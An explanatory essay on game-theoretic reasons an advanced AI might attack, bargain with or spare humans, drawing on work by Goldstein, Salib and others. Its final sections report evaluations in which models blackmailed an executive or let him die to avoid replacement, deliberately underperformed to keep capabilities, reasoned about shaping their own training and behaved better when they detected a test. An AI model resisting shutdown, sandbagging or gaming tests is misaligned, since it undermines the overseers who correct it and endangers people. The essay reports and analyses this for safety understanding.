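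Killing everyone is nevertheless a roundabout way to prevent a rival. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, notes that each step in making advanced chips depends on only a few key players. An AI that controlled a handful of factories could presumably stop humans from building a competitor without killing them. If several companies already had AIs of similar strength, killing humans would not remove those rivals. An AI much better than humans at designing new AIs would have more to fear from other machines, including its own successors, than from human engineers.

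The rival motive is therefore strongest for an AI that is ahead of all others but cannot yet control what humans build.

### Why humans and AI might fail to make a deal

In the bargaining model of war, both sides normally prefer some deal to fighting. Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially serious between humans and AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. These AIs would not need their own government to go to war, because the conflict could be a civil war, as most wars now are.

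One obstacle is an information failure. It is hard to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war against humans from its exam scores. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, the weapons might be mostly digital, and the AI might make decisions much faster than a human. Researchers also know little about how AI systems reach their decisions.

This uncertainty would be harmless if both sides were uncertain in the same way. Goldstein expects them to disagree, partly because they may analyse evidence differently and partly because many people assume that an AI can only be a docile tool. Someone who assumes this will put the human chance of victory at 1 and offer much less than an AI that thought the odds were even would accept.

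An AI that had read most of what humans have written might understand them better than they understood it. If they underestimated its strength, it could correct them by demonstrating that strength, but that would give them a reason to switch it off while they still could. Humans might therefore go on underestimating it until it was too late to bargain.

The second obstacle is the power shift. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large one: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves, so that each advance speeds up the next. Humans could foresee that in a few years an AI would no longer need to honour today's bargain, so they might attack first. The AI, expecting this, might strike before they did.

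Some bargains would shift power between humans and the AI. If the AI accepted a reliable off switch, the human chance of winning a later conflict might rise from 50 to 90 percent. If war would destroy 20 percent of everything, the share the AI could expect from fighting would fall from 40 to 8 percent, and humans could then take almost everything from it without a fight. Letting the AI improve itself would have the opposite effect. Even a small concession could therefore be too dangerous to make, like giving up a river crossing in Fearon's model of territory.

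Goldstein's third cause explains how a limited conflict could turn into an attempt to wipe out the other side. Armies often stop at lines that both sides can recognise, such as a coast, a border, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these lines *focal points*. Many depend on symmetry between the two sides. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own.

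An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. Goldstein uses a simple game to show why this matters. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other side will too. Human enemies can get that confidence from centuries of precedent, but there would be no precedent for the first war between humans and AI.

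### Goldstein's remedies and their limit

For information failures, Goldstein recommends better measurements of what AI can do, war games that include AI, and more research into how it reasons. For power shifts, he suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out runaway self-improvement.

He suggests stranger remedies for missing focal points. Humans could give AIs physical bodies, separate civilian AIs from military ones, or grant them a territory such as Antarctica whose borders both sides could recognise. They could also publish a price list that matched each human city with a particular cluster of computers, an idea from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests more trade, and democratic institutions that include AIs, since democracies rarely fight one another.

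Some of these measures conflict. A territory might give both sides a place to stop fighting, but it would also give the AI a base where humans could not easily switch it off. Goldstein would like AIs to reason like humans so that both sides reach the same forecasts, but he also suggests giving AIs very different designs from one another so that they would struggle to join forces. Better measurement could remove an information failure without solving the commitment problem. If both sides agreed that the AI would be unbeatable in five years, humans would have a clearer reason to attack now.

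The limit on capabilities addresses the cause most directly, but it works only if every developer obeys it. It must also take effect before AI grows much stronger than humans, because Goldstein's models do not apply to a vastly stronger opponent. His paper therefore helps explain how a war might start in the middle stage of the table above, but it does not predict what an AI would do in the late stage.

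### A game in which legal rights make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game with the following payoffs. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Only the order of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose this one because it is the hardest to escape.

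Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A right not to be deleted might seem more promising. Humans would still make the AI work for them, but they would have to leave it a share of their 5,000. The AI would obey if its share were more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight. The share must also be less than 2,000. If it were more, humans would keep less than 3,000 and would do better to leave the AI alone, and an AI that expected this would attack them. A share of 1,500 would meet both conditions.

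But this peace depends on the payoffs. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, an AI that received more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 2,999, so no share would keep the peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would lose by keeping it and could change the law later.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that AIs and humans can both gain from trade. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce that contract, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless because there might be no court left to enforce it after a war. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

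The trades must also come quickly enough if the parties value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that the parties would then generally just need more trades, but this works only if the value declines slowly enough from one trade to the next. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less to them than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000. To exceed 5,000, the decline has to be less than 0.06 percent per trade. Frequent trades would make this condition easy to meet. At a thousand a year, the parties could discount the future by up to 45 percent a year.

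Trust remains a problem even when trade is worth more than conquest. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The more a side stands to gain from trade, the less sure it needs to be that the other won't attack.

| Total value of trade to each side | How sure each must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
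| 20,000 | 6% |

Contract rights therefore make peace possible but do not guarantee it. They work best when both sides expect to become much richer. Peace also requires that neither side know in advance which trade will be the last. If they knew, each would want to attack just before that trade, and the other would want to attack even earlier.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite research showing less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

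### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Trade protects humans only while an AI wants something from them. If it wanted only their land and raw materials, it would have no reason to keep trading after buying these. Salib and Goldstein therefore base their argument on human labour and comparative advantage. Korhonen also uses comparative advantage in his case for trade between stars.

Suppose an AI can either repair ten machines in an hour or use the hour for research worth 1,000. A human can repair one machine an hour. Ten hours of human work therefore save the AI one hour, so it gains by hiring humans at any hourly wage below 100, even though it repairs machines ten times faster than they do.

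This argument assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it could easily make another copy of itself to do the repairs, they would not take time from its research. A human also needs food, land and energy. If the same resources could support a robot that repairs five machines an hour, the AI would do better to replace the human. Horses were as strong as ever after the tractor and the car were invented, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

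Legal rights for AI could even speed up such a decline. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Machines kill some violent protesters as pests, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody set out to exterminate humanity.

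Contract rights might prevent a sudden attack, but humans could still be slowly outbid for the things they need to live. Their position would resemble that of the weaker state in Fearon's model, which loses its territory piece by piece without a war.

### Whether an indifferent AI would kill humans anyway

The threat threshold matters only if an AI would otherwise let humans live. An AI that neither feared nor cared about humans might still kill them for their resources. It could burn plants and animals for energy to start its projects sooner, and use the Sun's energy as well. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched the planet.

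An AI that cared about humans even slightly could spare them while giving up very little energy. The plants on an average square metre of land contain only about as much energy as a week of sunlight delivers there, and Earth as a whole intercepts about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output. The AI might also spare humans for scientific study, or because it was unsure how some other powerful being would react if it killed them.

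These reasons for sparing humans are weaker than they look. If sparing them also means delaying construction or working around an inhabited planet, the AI gives up far more than the energy they need. An AI interested in humans for science or trade might keep recordings of their brains and kill the people. Even an AI that valued life might not protect humans, because if it only liked having living things around, it might prefer to design better ones. But an AI that respected other beings' boundaries would leave humans alone even if it had no special fondness for them.

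People sometimes compare an advanced AI's relationship with humans to humans' relationship with ants, with whom we do not trade. Ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, in return for very little food. The trade fails mainly because nobody can explain the offer to them. An AI and humans could talk, and even humans with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way. A much stronger party can therefore have a reason to trade, but an AI might eventually stop if it found a better use for whatever it was giving humans in return.

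Another argument for optimism is that most species cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another rather than exterminating or enslaving one another. Humans could probably wipe out jellyfish with enough effort, but avoiding them is easier. A more capable AI would be better at attacking humans, but also better at cooperating with them or avoiding them, so greater capability alone does not make an attack more likely.

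The comparison between AI and other species depends on which species one counts. Most pairs of species have little to do with each other, so their peaceful coexistence is weak evidence about how humans and an AI would interact if both wanted the same electricity, land and computers. Humans have driven many species extinct by clearing forests, without seeing any of them as a threat.

### The AI's dependence on humans

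AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone could doom itself. It objects to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken parts. Data centre processors last only about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

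A very intelligent AI might work all this out, but it could not be sure of success without trying, and people would probably notice if it built its own chip industry. AI Impacts therefore concludes that killing everyone first and learning to make chips later would be an unacceptable risk for an AI with long-term goals. An AI without such goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize control.

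One reader of the article objected that it does not seriously try to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that the AI would need humans for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. If so, the AI's dependence on humans would delay an attack without ruling it out.

The AI's dependence on humans raises *C* in the decision rule. If the AI would lose 60 of its 100 units when human industry stopped, its threshold in the middle stage would be 70 percent instead of 11 percent, and it would leave humans alone. If robots then took over the power stations and chip factories, *C* could fall back to 1 and the AI would attack. Humans might welcome each new robot as a convenience and not notice when the AI no longer needed them.

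An AI's dependence on humans also protects them less if they don't depend on the AI. Suppose that in the game above, an AI would get only 2,500 from attacking peaceful humans, because it needs them. It would then prefer peace, which gives it 3,000. But humans would still get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, so the AI should expect them to attack, and it does better by fighting back. Peace requires that humans also have more to lose than to gain by destroying the AI.

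### How models react when people threaten them

Researchers can already observe how AI systems behave when people threaten to replace them or change their goals. In a 2025 test, the AI company Anthropic gave each of 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It could accept its replacement, argue against it, or use the affair to blackmail the executive.

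Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. In Anthropic's variations of the scenario, some models blackmailed the executive when he planned to replace them with a model that had the same goal, and some did so when the company's new direction conflicted with their goal but nobody threatened to replace them. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, they almost never did. In a more extreme version, many models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

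Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. It placed the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and left the model few other ways to save itself, so the model might just have been continuing a story. Anthropic accepted that the setting was artificial and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. There is some evidence against the critics' explanation, because Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. However, the researchers only sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so something else about those runs might explain the difference.

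A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity so that it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the UK's AI Security Institute repeated such an experiment on GLM-5, a Chinese model. The team found that changes that should have had nothing to do with testing, derived from sentences about where someone had put a book, altered the blackmail rate as much as the changes aimed at test awareness. If so, a shift in the rate after a targeted change does not show that awareness of being tested had kept the model from blackmail.

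Other tests have found responses to threats that fall short of blackmail. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in tests so that its capabilities would not be removed and it could use them for a long-term goal. It behaved deceptively less often than o3, an earlier model. The goals that the testers gave it at the start strongly affected the results, so such experiments are better evidence of what a model will do for a goal it has been told to pursue than of whether it has dangerous goals of its own.

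### Models that think about their own training

In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might influence future models, though nobody had tried to make it do so. It might consider, for example, that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the habit. Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed this reasoning in transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training or future models, and they describe it in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*.

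Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". It is relevant to the fear of retraining because an AI can't try to protect its goals until it understands that training can change them. GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could reason the same way. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's elaborate attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. In that case, it might not have begun with any wish for self-preservation.

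OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes noticed the risk but went ahead. Its output also sometimes included a request for the developers to leave that output out of training or give it a low score. Such a request does little to protect the model from its developers, so reasoning about training can also lead a model to help them.

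### What such tests cannot show

AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the previous version's only from 57 to 53 percent. Good behaviour from a model that knows it is being tested may therefore not show how it will behave otherwise.

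Even if a model could not recognise a test, the test would not show whether the model would attack humans once it could win. The models in these experiments could embarrass an imaginary executive, but they had no prospect of defeating humanity. They were in the early stage of the table, where an AI leaves humans alone whether it is harmless or merely too weak to win. If both kinds of AI would behave equally well in a test, good behaviour cannot show which kind is being tested.

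Bad behaviour is more informative. The blackmail results show that some models would harm a person to avoid replacement, at least in a fictional scenario, which makes it harder to assume that a more capable AI would accept shutdown. But a far superior system might have different goals and would have many more options. A weak model may resort to blackmail as its only apparent way to avoid replacement, whereas a far stronger one could disable the off switch without blackmailing the executive.
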